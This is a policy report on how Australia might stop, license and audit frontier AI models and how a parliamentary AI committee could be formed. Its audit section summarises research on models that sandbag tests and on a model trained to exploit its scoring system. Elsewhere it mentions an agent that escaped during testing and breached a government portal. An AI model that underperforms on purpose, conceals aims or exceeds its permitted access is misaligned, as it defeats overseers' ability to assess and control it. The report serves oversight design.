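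The act could let the regulator issue an interim order for about two weeks if it reasonably believed that the model posed a serious and imminent danger. The regulator would have to give the developer its reasons and the test results, which the developer could then try to reproduce. To extend the order, the regulator would have to meet a higher standard, such as showing that serious harm was likely and that no lesser measure would prevent it. The developer could appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace a government decision with its own, and then to the Federal Court on points of law. Part of the hearing would have to be private, because a public account of how the model breaks into hospital computer systems would help others copy the attack.

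Measures short of stopping the model are worth considering because many businesses will depend on it. The regulator could order the developer to switch off one capability, stop accepting new customers or disconnect the model's agents from the internet. It could also give hospitals and other essential services time to move to another model.

An Australian order could prevent a foreign developer from supplying a model to Australian customers, but could not stop the developer from training or using it in California. That would require the American government's cooperation or, for models trained in Australia, a condition on the use of Australian data centres.

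### Permission before release, or orders after it?

Under a licensing system, a developer must show that a model is safe enough before it gets permission to train or release it, and any delay protects the public. If the regulator instead issues orders after release, it must show that the model is dangerous, and customers are exposed while it gathers the evidence. For open-weight models, an order may come too late to be useful.

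Licensing has serious drawbacks, however. A small regulator would hold up every release, including those of harmless models, and its approval might give customers false confidence. Large companies can wait for a licence more easily than smaller rivals can. The regulator would also need a standard for "safe enough", which no government has yet written for frontier models. And a licence for release would not cover a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agent did, unless developers also needed one for training or internal use.

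Some campaigners would ban the most dangerous systems instead of licensing them. ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour member of parliament Alex Sobel introduced, to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence within the United Kingdom. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill would prohibit systems able to displace or get around the human authorities responsible for security, create criminal offences and provide for monitoring of earlier steps towards such systems. The government does not sponsor the bill, and bills without government sponsorship very rarely become law. Under a ban, officials would not have to decide case by case how much risk is acceptable, but they would have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone had finished building it.

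Governments have begun to examine frontier models before release, even without a licensing law. The law firm TLT (2026) notes that the White House's new framework and the British institute both now give their governments this early access. A government that finds a danger can ask the developer to wait, but without a stop power it cannot force a delay.

Australia could turn early access into a short waiting period. Developers would submit their safety evidence perhaps 30 days before release and could go ahead unless the regulator objected. Full licensing would apply only to irreversible steps, mainly publishing the weights of a very capable model. Australia already imposes a waiting period on large mergers. Since January 2026, businesses planning one have had to notify the ACCC and wait for its decision. The ACCC has 30 working days for its first assessment.

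### The American order of June 2026

The United States has no federal act that lets an official stop a dangerous model, but its government stopped two models in June 2026. At the start of the month, the White House published an executive order that set up voluntary government previews of powerful models. A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for general use. Three days after that, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company an export control directive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI.

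The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it did so late that same Friday.

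The government cited national security. RUSI adds that there was a disagreement about a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which adversaries might have exploited. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Customers had been without the models for almost three weeks.

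According to the University of Surrey, the department required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing the models to any foreign person. Though legally a licensing requirement, this was in effect a stop order. It shows that a government without a dedicated power to stop a model may still find a way when it is alarmed enough, in this case by using a law written for a different purpose.

Export controls suited the problem poorly because they restrict access by nationality. As written, the order let an American criminal keep using the models but barred an Australian hospital and some of the engineers who might have fixed the flaw. Anthropic's customers had no set date for a decision. The main US export control statute also exempts export control decisions from the general law that companies use to challenge government agencies in court. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic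 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they now needed ways to check their users' nationality, though such checks would not make a model safer.

EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as supporting a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company would prefer a process that lets it contest decisions, but the public would benefit from one too. RUSI worries that governments are quietly removing decisions about who may use frontier models from public debate. An act that required the government to publish its reasons would reopen some of those decisions to debate.

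There are also arguments against a dedicated power in this case. The order worked within hours, and a law requiring notices and hearings might have been slower, although an interim order would avoid most of the delay. A more precise power could also be easier to abuse. The June order was so disruptive that the government had a strong reason to end it quickly, whereas an order against one unpopular company's product might stay in place for years without much protest. This is a good reason to make every order expire unless the regulator can justify it again.

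A new power to stop a model would not remove the government's existing powers. If an AI act allowed appeals and an emergency law did not, a minister might choose the emergency law. An Australian act should therefore specify when its procedure is the only one the government may use, and require the government to tell parliament whenever it uses another law to stop a model.

No Australian statute could have restored access for Australian customers in June. MLex reports that in July a British parliamentary committee on science and technology concluded that the restrictions showed even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that researchers had given members of parliament the same warning that week. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate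 guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such an agreement could at least give Australia advance notice, so that hospitals and government agencies had time to switch to another model before an American order took effect.

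## How can a state audit AI models built abroad?

A state can write strong audit powers into its law, but when a model is on computers in another country, the state's auditors still need the developer to let them in. Australia can make cooperation a condition of doing business with Australians, which should be enough to get documents and supervised tests from companies that value the Australian market. It is probably not enough to put Australian inspectors inside a laboratory in California. That would need the American government's consent and would be easier to do jointly with other countries.

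An audit power here means a state's legal power to demand information about an AI system, test it, or inspect the company that makes it. Governments also use "audit" in an older sense, for the Auditor-General's checks on how departments run their programs, which now include their use of AI.

### Six levels of access

Audit powers form a rough ladder, from asking questions to questioning staff under oath.

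| Power | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written demands for information | The developer's own test results, incident records and safety procedures | Anything the developer has not noticed or written down |
| Testing through the ordinary interface | How the product behaves for customers | Abilities that safeguards hide, and models not yet on sale |
| Testing with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | Abilities that the model itself conceals |
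| Access to weights and training records | Hidden abilities or aims, and how they arose | Whether staff follow the company's safety rules |
| Inspectors on site | Daily practice, security and internal use of models | Whatever happens where the inspectors are not looking |
| Compelled interviews after an incident | Who knew what, and when | Problems that nobody noticed |

A regulator can send the same written demand to every developer with little effort, but each company answers from its own records. OpenAI may not have discovered the Medicare breach until August, so in July it could have truthfully told an Australian regulator that it knew of no such incident.

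A regulator can test a released model with an ordinary customer account, although the developer may have the right under its terms of use to close the accounts of people who probe for dangerous behaviour. The results are hard to interpret because developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters over questions and answers. If a model refuses to plan an attack on a hospital network, the regulator learns that the safeguards stopped that request, but not whether the model could have planned the attack. To find out, the regulator needs a version without the safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

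Even that version may not show everything it can do, because a model can "sandbag", or do worse on a test than it is able to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform, and a team of auditors tried to identify those. The auditors could not do so reliably, and questioning the models from outside failed when a sandbagging model imitated a weaker one well. A little extra training on the test task, sometimes with a single correct example, brought out the hidden ability. But the training also raised the scores of some honest models, so it was more useful for measuring ability than for catching deception. This method also requires the right to retrain the model, which a customer account for a leading model does not usually include.

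Similar evidence supports asking to see training records. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the aim. The fourth team could only question the model, and failed. The study tested one model with a planted aim, so the success rate may not carry over to commercial products. Still, a law that only let a state's auditors question a model would give them no more access than the fourth team had.

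Auditors can lose some independence when they rely on a developer to grant them more access voluntarily. OpenAI gave METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, unusually detailed information for its 2025 report on GPT-5, including the model's full reasoning. Because the information was sensitive, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it. A regulator with a legal right to the same information would not have to accept that condition.

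Even extensive access may provide little assurance, meaning the confidence that an audit justifies, because the company can choose which documents to hand over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) therefore proposes four "AI assurance levels". An audit at the lowest level is limited in time and relies heavily on trusting the company. At the highest level, auditors check continuously, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. This target is modest but probably realistic, since nobody has yet shown how to carry out an audit at the highest level.

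Auditors also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company uses. They can check the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A hash of the weights does not cover the filters, instructions and software tools around the model, which the company can change every day.

Audit results also go out of date quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to the British parliament, Narayan (2026) reported AI Security Institute tests of how long a cyber task the leading models can finish dependably. From late 2024 onwards, that length had been doubling every five months. The newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, the length would grow more than fivefold between annual audits. An act should tie audits to events, such as the first internal use of a new model, rather than to fixed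 dates.

### The European powers, step by step

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act contain the most developed audit powers over general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to use them since 2 August 2026, though developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties. The Commission's AI Office does most of the work, in roughly this order:

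1. The office may open a structured dialogue with the developer, to ask informally about its testing and safeguards. This step is optional.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents that the act already requires the developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The demand must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for wrong or misleading answers. The act's panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to send one.
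3. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also go straight to an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the scientific panel.
4. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.
5. The Commission then requests access to the model. This can be through an application programming interface (API), the connection that lets one piece of software send requests to another, or through other suitable technical means, including source code.
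6. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it.

Requesting documents first can spare developers an unnecessary evaluation. It also lets a reluctant company delay repeatedly, because each request has its own deadline and the company can dispute whether its last answer was sufficient.

Article 91 covers written demands, and Article 92 clearly covers testing through an interface. Its wording also seems broad enough to cover testing without safeguards and access to weights, but it names source code and not weights. For a language model, source code is less useful than weights because it describes how the model runs rather than what it has learned. A developer could argue that its weights were not a "suitable" means. An Australian act could avoid this argument by naming weights, training records and versions without safeguards.

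Neither article lets officials inspect premises or compel interviews. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further, allowing the Commission to inspect the premises of very large online platforms. The office would also have a weaker case for examining a model that its developer had not put on the European market.

The EU's AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep the documents and answer to the AI Office. This gives the Commission someone to contact and hold responsible. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Australia could easily copy the rule.

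The Commission's powers are four months old, so there is little public record of their use. The Commission does not have to publish its requests, and outsiders may not learn how often it uses Article 91 unless a case ends in a fine or court. An Australian act could require the regulator to tell parliament each year how many demands it had made, at which level, and how long companies took to comply.

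### Access and verification in Britain

Britain has tried to test AI models without such powers. At the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. By the following year, according to Computer Weekly, members of parliament were worried by reports that the British institute had been unable to get some of those models. In July 2025 a member asked the government whether it would give the institute statutory powers. The minister's answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), restated the policy of regulating AI at the point of use.

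The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory access and the lack of independent verification as separate gaps, and closing one does not close the other. A law could let the state examine a model without anyone checking the safety claims that the developer makes to its customers, or it could require every developer to hire an outside firm to verify those claims but give the state no access of its own.

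The committee also sees a commercial opportunity in verification and thinks Britain could lead the world in exporting AI assurance services to companies and governments. Australia might be a sensible customer, since it has few specialists of its own. But in a commercial market, developers could still hire lenient evaluators. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. To avoid this, the Australian regulator could accredit evaluators, assign one to each developer and bill the developer.

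State testers need supervision too. Narayan told parliament that the AI Security Institute reported one of the summer's incidents in which agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. A public body that runs powerful models without their safeguards can have an accident, just as a company can. The incident reporting rules in an Australian act should therefore apply to the institute and to any evaluator the regulator appoints.

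### Resident inspectors for AI companies

The Australian inquiry's plan to place independent experts inside AI companies would go higher up the ladder.

American nuclear power plants have had something similar since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two full-time resident inspectors at each operating plant, where they have an office. The operator must give them the same immediate access as its own employees, subject to security and radiation safety rules, and must not warn staff that an inspector is coming. The NRC employs the inspectors and limits how many years they spend at one plant, so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect. Fees from the industry cover most of the NRC's costs.

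Resident inspectors learn things that no demand for documents would reveal. They hear what worries the engineers, notice when a repair keeps being postponed, and can tell whether people follow the written procedure on a night shift. A resident expert at an AI company could see whether staff read a monitoring system's alerts or routinely dismiss them. Such an expert might have heard about the Medicare breach in August instead of September.

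On-site inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over years while the plant had resident inspectors. On-site inspection helps only if inspectors know what to look for and their superiors act on what they report.

The larger differences between the two cases are legal. An American plant needs a licence from the NRC to run, and the inspectors enforce it in their own country. Australian experts in San Francisco would have no official authority. They would need visas and the company's agreement, and they would be subject to American export controls, which can treat showing restricted technology to a foreign national as an export. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic would presumably have shut out an Australian inspector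 along with other foreign nationals, just when Australia most wanted to know what was wrong with the model.

A reactor is also in one place, while an AI company runs thousands of experiments at once on computers in several countries. An expert with a desk at the company but no access to its internal systems would see very little. The equivalent of walking around the plant is permission to read experiment logs, incident channels and the records of the company's own monitoring.

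If twenty governments each placed two experts at every large developer, each company would host forty people with different instructions and security clearances. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies similar to the British institute. A shared team that gave each government the same reports would be much more practical. Australia would give up some control over what the team examined, but would get more than any company is likely to give Australia alone.

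In its review of the Medicare breach, PM&C proposed gentler measures. It called close cooperation with industry the foundation of Australia's approach to cyber security and thought the same should apply to AI. Its recommendations include working with a taskforce that OpenAI has set up for Australia and the staff exchanges described earlier. Exchanges would be easier to arrange than resident inspectors and could start before parliament passes an act. They would not replace inspectors, because the company could end an exchange if a visitor caused it difficulty.

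### Early access in return for training in Australia

The inquiry proposed letting developers train models in Australia in return for giving security agencies early access. This assumes that developers want to train there, and at least one does. The Queenslander reports that Anthropic asked the inquiry to allow it, partly so that Australia would have advanced models for defence. Anthropic also argued that copyright law was preventing this and asked for targeted exemptions. The government therefore has something to offer, but the access condition will apply to very little training until the copyright question is settled. According to Dynamic Business, the inquiry wanted companies to pay Australian creators and face penalties if they did not. The more parliament requires companies to pay, the less likely they are to accept the access condition as well.

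If a company trained a model in Australia, Australian courts and inspectors could reach the computers holding the weights while they were there. But the company could encrypt the weights, spread the training across data centres in several countries, or move the model abroad as soon as training ended. An access condition would therefore have to require the company to provide copies of the weights at agreed stages of training, and to do the same for later versions wherever it trained them.

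The condition would also miss most frontier models, which companies would keep training elsewhere. Some Australian companies think the bargain is too modest. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports that witnesses told the committee the government should build domestic capability from the ground up instead of relying only on American companies to train models in Australia. An Australian developer would be far easier to audit, but the audit would reveal nothing about the foreign models that most Australians use.

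Security agencies are an odd choice as the only recipients of access. They have secure buildings and staff with clearances, and they know how attackers work. But an agency that finds a model can discover unknown flaws in foreign software may want to use that ability quietly, while a safety regulator would want to warn people. Secrecy rules could also keep the findings from the regulator and parliament. If the government adopts this idea, the AI Safety Institute should get access at the same time, and the agencies should have to tell the regulator about any danger to the public.

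### What two court cases show about reach

Australia has already tested its power over a foreign technology company in court. Its eSafety Commissioner had two disputes with X Corp, the American owner of the social network formerly called Twitter, and they ended differently.

In February 2023 the commissioner sent Twitter a legal notice with questions about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. She found the answers incomplete and fined the company A$610,500 that October. X Corp argued that it did not have to answer, because Twitter, Inc. had ceased to exist when it merged into X Corp in March 2023. The Federal Court rejected this in October 2024, and X Corp lost its appeal in July 2025.

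The other dispute began in April 2024, after a man stabbed a bishop during a church service in Sydney. The commissioner ordered X Corp to remove 65 posts showing the attack. The company blocked them in Australia, but people could still reach them by disguising their location, so she asked the court to have them hidden worldwide. The court granted a short interim order and then refused to extend it. The judge thought a worldwide ban went beyond the reasonable steps the law required, and that courts in other countries would be unlikely to respect it. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

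An audit demand is closer to the notice in the case the commissioner won, because it requires a company to give information to an Australian regulator and does not change what people in other countries can see or do. A demand to test a model through a secure connection should be defensible on the same basis, but a demand to search an office in San Francisco would not be.

Even in the successful case, twenty-nine months passed between the notice and the end of the appeal, and a frontier model can be released and replaced in that time. An AI act should require the company to provide access during any appeal, unless a court orders otherwise, and should specify that a merger or a change of name does not cancel a demand. Collecting a fine abroad is also difficult, because American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' penalties.

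The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act gives the Australian government much stronger powers, but only over infrastructure in Australia, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI computers that ran the agent. In a serious cyber incident, the home affairs minister can authorise the Australian Signals Directorate to intervene directly in a company's computers. This is a last resort and requires the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister. For the most important systems, officials can also order the operator to assess its vulnerabilities, or to install software that sends the directorate technical information about the system. That is already a form of continuous audit, and parliament could extend it to data centres that train frontier models.

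### Customers, contracts and data centres

Since Australian officials cannot enter a foreign laboratory by force, they need something the company would rather not lose.

Access to customers is a state's broadest form of leverage over foreign developers, but it depends on the developer wanting to stay in the market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and returned about four weeks later. In January 2025 the authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block, but anyone could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models.

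Australia is also a smaller market than the European Union, with less than a tenth of its economic output. In 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week rather than accept a law that would have made it pay publishers, and restored it after the government agreed to amendments. The Queenslander reports that Google told the inquiry that acting alone on AI rules could isolate Australia from international standards and delay its access to new technology. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry supported standards, provided they followed an international approach. Google has an interest in giving this warning, but it is fair when applied to unusual demands. A company that already prepares documents and test access for the EU's AI Office would have little reason to leave because Australia requested the same documents and access.

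Audit rights in government purchasing contracts cover fewer companies but are easier to enforce. A department can require notice of incidents, access for testing and the right to end the contract if the company refuses. A foreign court is more likely to enforce a commercial promise than another government's fine. But the contract would normally cover only the product the department buys, and departments often buy AI through a reseller or as part of an office software package. In those cases, the government could require the main contractor to obtain the same rights from the developer.

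Local data centres are hard to move and give the state physical access to equipment. But inspecting a data centre that only runs finished models for Australian customers would reveal little about how the developer trained them. The planned act relies on companies wanting to operate in Australia, so market access will be the government's main source of leverage unless it adds others.

### Trade secrets, leaks and trade agreements

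Developers will object that an audit exposes their most valuable secrets. The details of how a company trained a model may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and an auditor may later work for one. Regulators of medicines and banks already handle comparable secrets, under laws that punish staff who disclose them. An AI act could apply the waiting period for former regulator staff to outside auditors too, and could let the regulator see training records without keeping copies. Some risk will remain because auditors will remember what they learn, which is a reason to request the most sensitive records only when a less intrusive audit has left a specific question open.

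Leaks are a more serious concern, because stolen weights would endanger the public as well as the company. Every government that holds a copy gives thieves another target, and the Medicare breach raises doubts about the security of Australian government servers. The usual answer is to leave the weights with the developer and have auditors work on the company's own computers. But the company could then watch the tests, learn the questions and train its next model to pass them, and the regulator would lose its best test. Auditors could reserve some questions for a separate secure facility and use the company's computers for work that depends on the weights. Several countries could share the facility, which would reduce both the number of copies of the weights and the cost.

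Trade agreements restrict some audit demands. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact that includes Australia, forbids members to require access to the source code of mass-market software as a condition of selling it, except for software used in critical infrastructure. The United States is not a member, and its free trade agreement with Australia, which took effect in 2005, has no such clause. Australia's 2020 digital agreement with Singapore has the clause but lets regulators demand source code for a specific investigation. It is unclear whether "source code" in either clause includes model weights. A demand linked to a particular safety concern is therefore less likely to breach these agreements than a rule that every developer must hand over code before it can sell anything.

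These agreements also require Australia to treat foreign companies no worse than its own in many areas. An audit rule that covers every frontier developer on the same terms should satisfy that, even if nearly all of them are American. Hendry reports that some witnesses wanted the government to buy from Australian companies, bypassing free trade agreements if necessary. The government should keep that proposal separate from its audit conditions, because combining them would make a safety rule look like protection for local industry.

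Political retaliation may be a greater risk than a legal challenge. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. Australia would be less exposed if it made the same demands as other governments, and Britain may help to coordinate those demands. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it chairs the G20. A convention in which governments recognised each other's audits would help Australia more than most countries, because it has few auditors and no frontier developer.

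### The Auditor-General and the government's own AI

None of these obstacles applies when the state audits its own agencies. Australia's Auditor-General is an independent officer who reports to parliament, and ministers cannot direct what the office examines. The Auditor-General can demand documents, enter government premises and take evidence under oath. The office already has several of the powers over government agencies that Australia is struggling to get over AI companies.

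An early example was an audit of the Australian Taxation Office, published in February 2025. The Auditor-General found that the office's arrangements for governing AI were only partly effective. Almost three-quarters of the AI models in use had no completed data ethics assessment, although the office's own policy called for one. Most were specialised models for jobs such as finding errors in tax returns, and a frontier AI act would not have covered them.

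An auditor needs to know where agencies use AI before examining how well they manage it. To help with this, the public accounts and audit committee asks in the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* for the annual survey of public servants to include questions on which AI tools staff use, where the tools come from, what tasks and decisions they affect, and what training staff have had. A survey would pick up employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone, which a list of official systems would not. Its accuracy would depend on what employees know, and many people do not know that the software they use at work contains AI.

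The Auditor-General can audit some contractors that receive public money, but only to examine how they carry out work for the government. If a department used a frontier model to sort visa applications, the office could check whether officials had tested the model, kept records and reviewed its mistakes. It could probably see what the contractor had promised. It would have no general right to examine the weights or question the engineers who trained the model abroad, unless the department had secured those rights in its contract.

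The office could also audit the new regulator and the AI Safety Institute, and its staff would not need to be AI specialists to do so. They could check how many access demands the regulator had made, whether it had followed up refusals, and whether the institute's warnings had reached anyone able to act on them. Public auditors know how to find failures like the nine-day delay in passing on OpenAI's email.

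## What form and powers should the parliamentary committee have?

A parliamentary committee on AI will be most useful if it is permanent, can start its own inquiries and has staff who understand the technology. An act could guarantee all of this but would take months to pass, while the two houses could create a standing committee by resolution in a day. It is probably sensible to start with a resolution early in 2027 and write the committee into law once members know which powers they lack. Neither version would have much legal power over executives in California, so for evidence from abroad the committee would depend on the companies' goodwill and on what the regulator could obtain.

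### Three forms compared

| | Select committee | Standing committee created by resolution | Statutory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until its final report | Until the next election | Until parliament repeals the act, with new members after each election |
| Membership | Set by the resolution | Set by the resolution | Set by the act |
| Chair | Usually a government member | Usually a government member | Whoever the act allows |
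| Starting inquiries | Only within its terms of reference | Usually needs a referral from a minister or a house | As the act allows |
| Secret material | Whatever ministers agree to provide | Whatever ministers agree to provide | The act can create a right to it, with limits |
| Staff | Small temporary team | Small continuing team | The act can require specialists with security clearances |
| Abolition | Automatic | By resolution, or by not renewing it after an election | Needs another act |

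The government has a majority in the House of Representatives, so it can block any joint committee that depends on a resolution. Numbers in the Senate matter too. James McGrath's *Labor Greens reject inquiry into artificial intelligence* records that Labor and the Greens voted down an earlier Coalition motion for a joint select committee on AI. The 2026 motion passed because the government supported it. A government would have to get a repeal bill through the Senate to abolish a statutory committee, but it could still weaken the committee by appointing members late or choosing people with little interest in the subject.

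The chair has a lot of influence over which witnesses appear and how long members can question them. Most joint committees have a government chair, such as Jo Briskey, a Labor member of the House, in 2026. The Senate's references committees, which investigate subjects the Senate sends them, mostly have non-government chairs. A non-government chair would suit a committee whose job includes questioning ministers who are courting AI companies, but those ministers would have to agree to it.

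An opposition chair would add little where the two largest political groups, Labor and the Coalition, agree, as they largely do on attracting frontier training to Australia. The campaign group GetUp complained that the two dominated the 2026 inquiry. Reserving seats for the crossbench, the members who belong to neither group, would do more to bring in a different view. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights has up to six members from each house. The governing Labour Party currently holds six of the twelve seats, so it needs at least one vote from another party for a majority.

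The committee's power to start its own inquiries matters more than its name. A minister whose department had mishandled an AI incident would have little reason to refer it to a committee. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, a statutory committee that checks how the government spends money, can examine any of the Auditor-General's reports without needing anyone's approval. Parliament could give an AI committee a similar right to examine the regulator's reports by resolution, without passing an act.

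An act would help more with secret material. Any committee can hear evidence in private, and disclosing that evidence without permission is an offence. But ministers can withhold classified documents, and are more likely to do so if the committee's staff lack security clearances and secure storage. An act could give members a right to briefings, as an existing act does for the parliament's intelligence committee. In return, it would probably limit what the committee could examine and publish.

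Committee staff are usually parliamentary officials who organise hearings and draft reports. Few could judge whether a developer's test results support its safety claims. The British human rights committee can appoint specialist advisers, and an Australian committee could do the same. Two or three good advisers would cost very little compared with the regulator.

### The statutory committee proposed in 2025

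The public accounts committee made the most detailed Australian proposal in its report on the public service's use of AI, published on 4 March 2025 (Australian House of Representatives, *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*, 2025). The committee, chaired by Labor member and former minister Linda Burney, warned that AI was moving so fast that the government would soon find it too difficult to catch up on regulation and guidance (Riley, *Call for ‘continuous’ parliamentary oversight of AI in govt*).

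The committee recommended a statutory Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies. It would oversee the adoption of these systems "across the Australian government and more widely". The Parliament of Australia's list of recommendations gives six provisions for the act that would create it:

- Any legislation on the use of these technologies would automatically go to the committee for an inquiry.
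- The committee would review relevant laws and regulations for loopholes in the protection of human rights, democracy and freedoms.
- It would have to approve any new or amended legislative rules on the use of the technologies. (These are binding rules that a minister or agency makes under an act.)
- It would have to approve the rules and guidelines for their use in the public service, and any changes to them.
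- Statutory appointments directly related to the technologies would need its approval.
- It would report to parliament every year on the federal government's use of AI.

Automatic referral would prevent a government from rushing an AI bill past the members who know the subject best. Australia already has a similar process for large public works, which a parliamentary committee normally examines before construction starts. However, one parliament cannot bind the next in this way, so a later AI act would still be valid if both houses passed it without referral. The rule would therefore work only if breaking it were embarrassing.

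The rule is also very broad. Bills on tax, welfare and migration increasingly let computers make or assist decisions, and each such bill could count as legislation on the use of AI. A narrower rule could cover only bills that put duties on AI developers or authorise automated decisions. The committee could clear simple bills with a short note, and the houses could go ahead if it had not reported within, say, 30 days.

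The power to approve rules is harder to defend. Ministers' rules can usually take effect straight away, and either house can then disallow them within a limited number of sitting days. Under the 2025 proposal, a majority of a small committee could block a rule that both houses would have accepted. Approvals would also stop when an election is called, because even a statutory committee loses its members then. The House of Representatives ended its term on 28 March 2025, and the new parliament did not meet until 22 July. For almost four months, a regulator could not have made even an urgent change to a reporting deadline or a compute threshold.

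A committee that had approved a rule would find it awkward to criticise that rule later. A right to comment on drafts within a fixed period would give members influence without making them responsible for the final rule.

The power to approve appointments is the provision most worth keeping, because it would make it harder for a minister to install a compliant head of the AI safety regulator. The public accounts committee already has this power over the choice of Auditor-General.

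The November 2026 recommendation is less specific. Dynamic Business describes a dedicated committee that would monitor AI as it evolves, alongside the regulator. According to Xinhua's summary, the October letter asked for rapid reviews of new regulation "when required", which leaves open who would decide when to hold one. Only the 2025 version needs an act, because it would give members a formal role in making rules and appointments.

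The two proposals also responded to different problems. In 2025 the members worried about departments using AI badly, and in 2026 about a company whose agent had entered a government portal. A committee on the "adoption" of AI might have to argue about whether its remit covered an unreleased model in a foreign laboratory. The 2026 proposal is better aimed at frontier developers, but the 2025 proposal has stronger powers. An Australian act could combine the 2026 purpose with the annual report, the approval of appointments and a narrower form of automatic referral.

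### Summoning witnesses and documents

A committee's power to compel evidence comes from parliamentary privilege, the special legal rights that let parliament work without interference. Section 49 of the Australian Constitution gave both houses the powers that the British House of Commons had in 1901, and the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 limited some of them. The houses normally authorise their committees to send for people and documents, so all three forms of committee can have this power.

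A committee almost always begins by inviting a witness to appear. If the witness refuses, the committee can issue a summons. If the witness ignores the summons or will not answer questions, the committee cannot punish them itself and has to report the refusal to parliament. A house can then ask its privileges committee to investigate and decide whether the refusal was a contempt, meaning an improper interference with parliament's work. The maximum penalty for a company is a fine of A$25,000, which OpenAI earned in under a minute in 2025. For a person, the maximum is six months in prison or a fine of A$5,000.

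The House of Representatives last jailed anyone for contempt in 1955, and the Senate never has. The threat of prison still has some effect because it attracts publicity. In April 2024, the chair of a Senate inquiry into supermarket prices warned Brad Banducci, then chief executive of Woolworths, that he could face prison for avoiding a question about the company's profitability. The exchange made national news.

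These powers have no legal force outside Australia. In September 2023 a Senate select committee wanted to question Alan Joyce, who had just left as chief executive of the airline Qantas. He was overseas and declined. The committee could only threaten to summon him when he returned, and it presented its final report in October without hearing from him. An AI executive who lives in San Francisco could avoid a summons indefinitely by staying out of Australia.

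A parliamentary committee can sometimes obtain a foreign company's documents even when its chief executive refuses to appear. In November 2018 a British committee wanted internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The founder of an American company that was suing Facebook had copies and happened to be visiting London. Parliament's serjeant at arms went to his hotel, and the founder handed over the documents after members warned him of fines and imprisonment. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, turned down the same committee's invitations.

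An Australian committee could summon a company's staff in Sydney and demand documents from its local subsidiary. But a sales director is unlikely to know why engineers in California waited to report an incident, and the subsidiary can answer that the records belong to its parent company.

The large developers sent people to the 2026 inquiry, presumably because they wanted something from Australia, but attendance does not guarantee useful answers. In his comments on the 2024 Senate inquiry, Pocock criticised witnesses from Google, Meta and Amazon who "lacked transparency", a concern the rest of the committee shared.

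Privilege would also limit how an AI regulator could use committee evidence. To protect free speech in parliament, the 1987 act stops courts from using what witnesses tell a committee as evidence against them. If an executive admitted to a committee that the company had deliberately delayed a report, the regulator could not rely on the admission to win a penalty. It would have to prove the delay from documents it obtained under its own powers.

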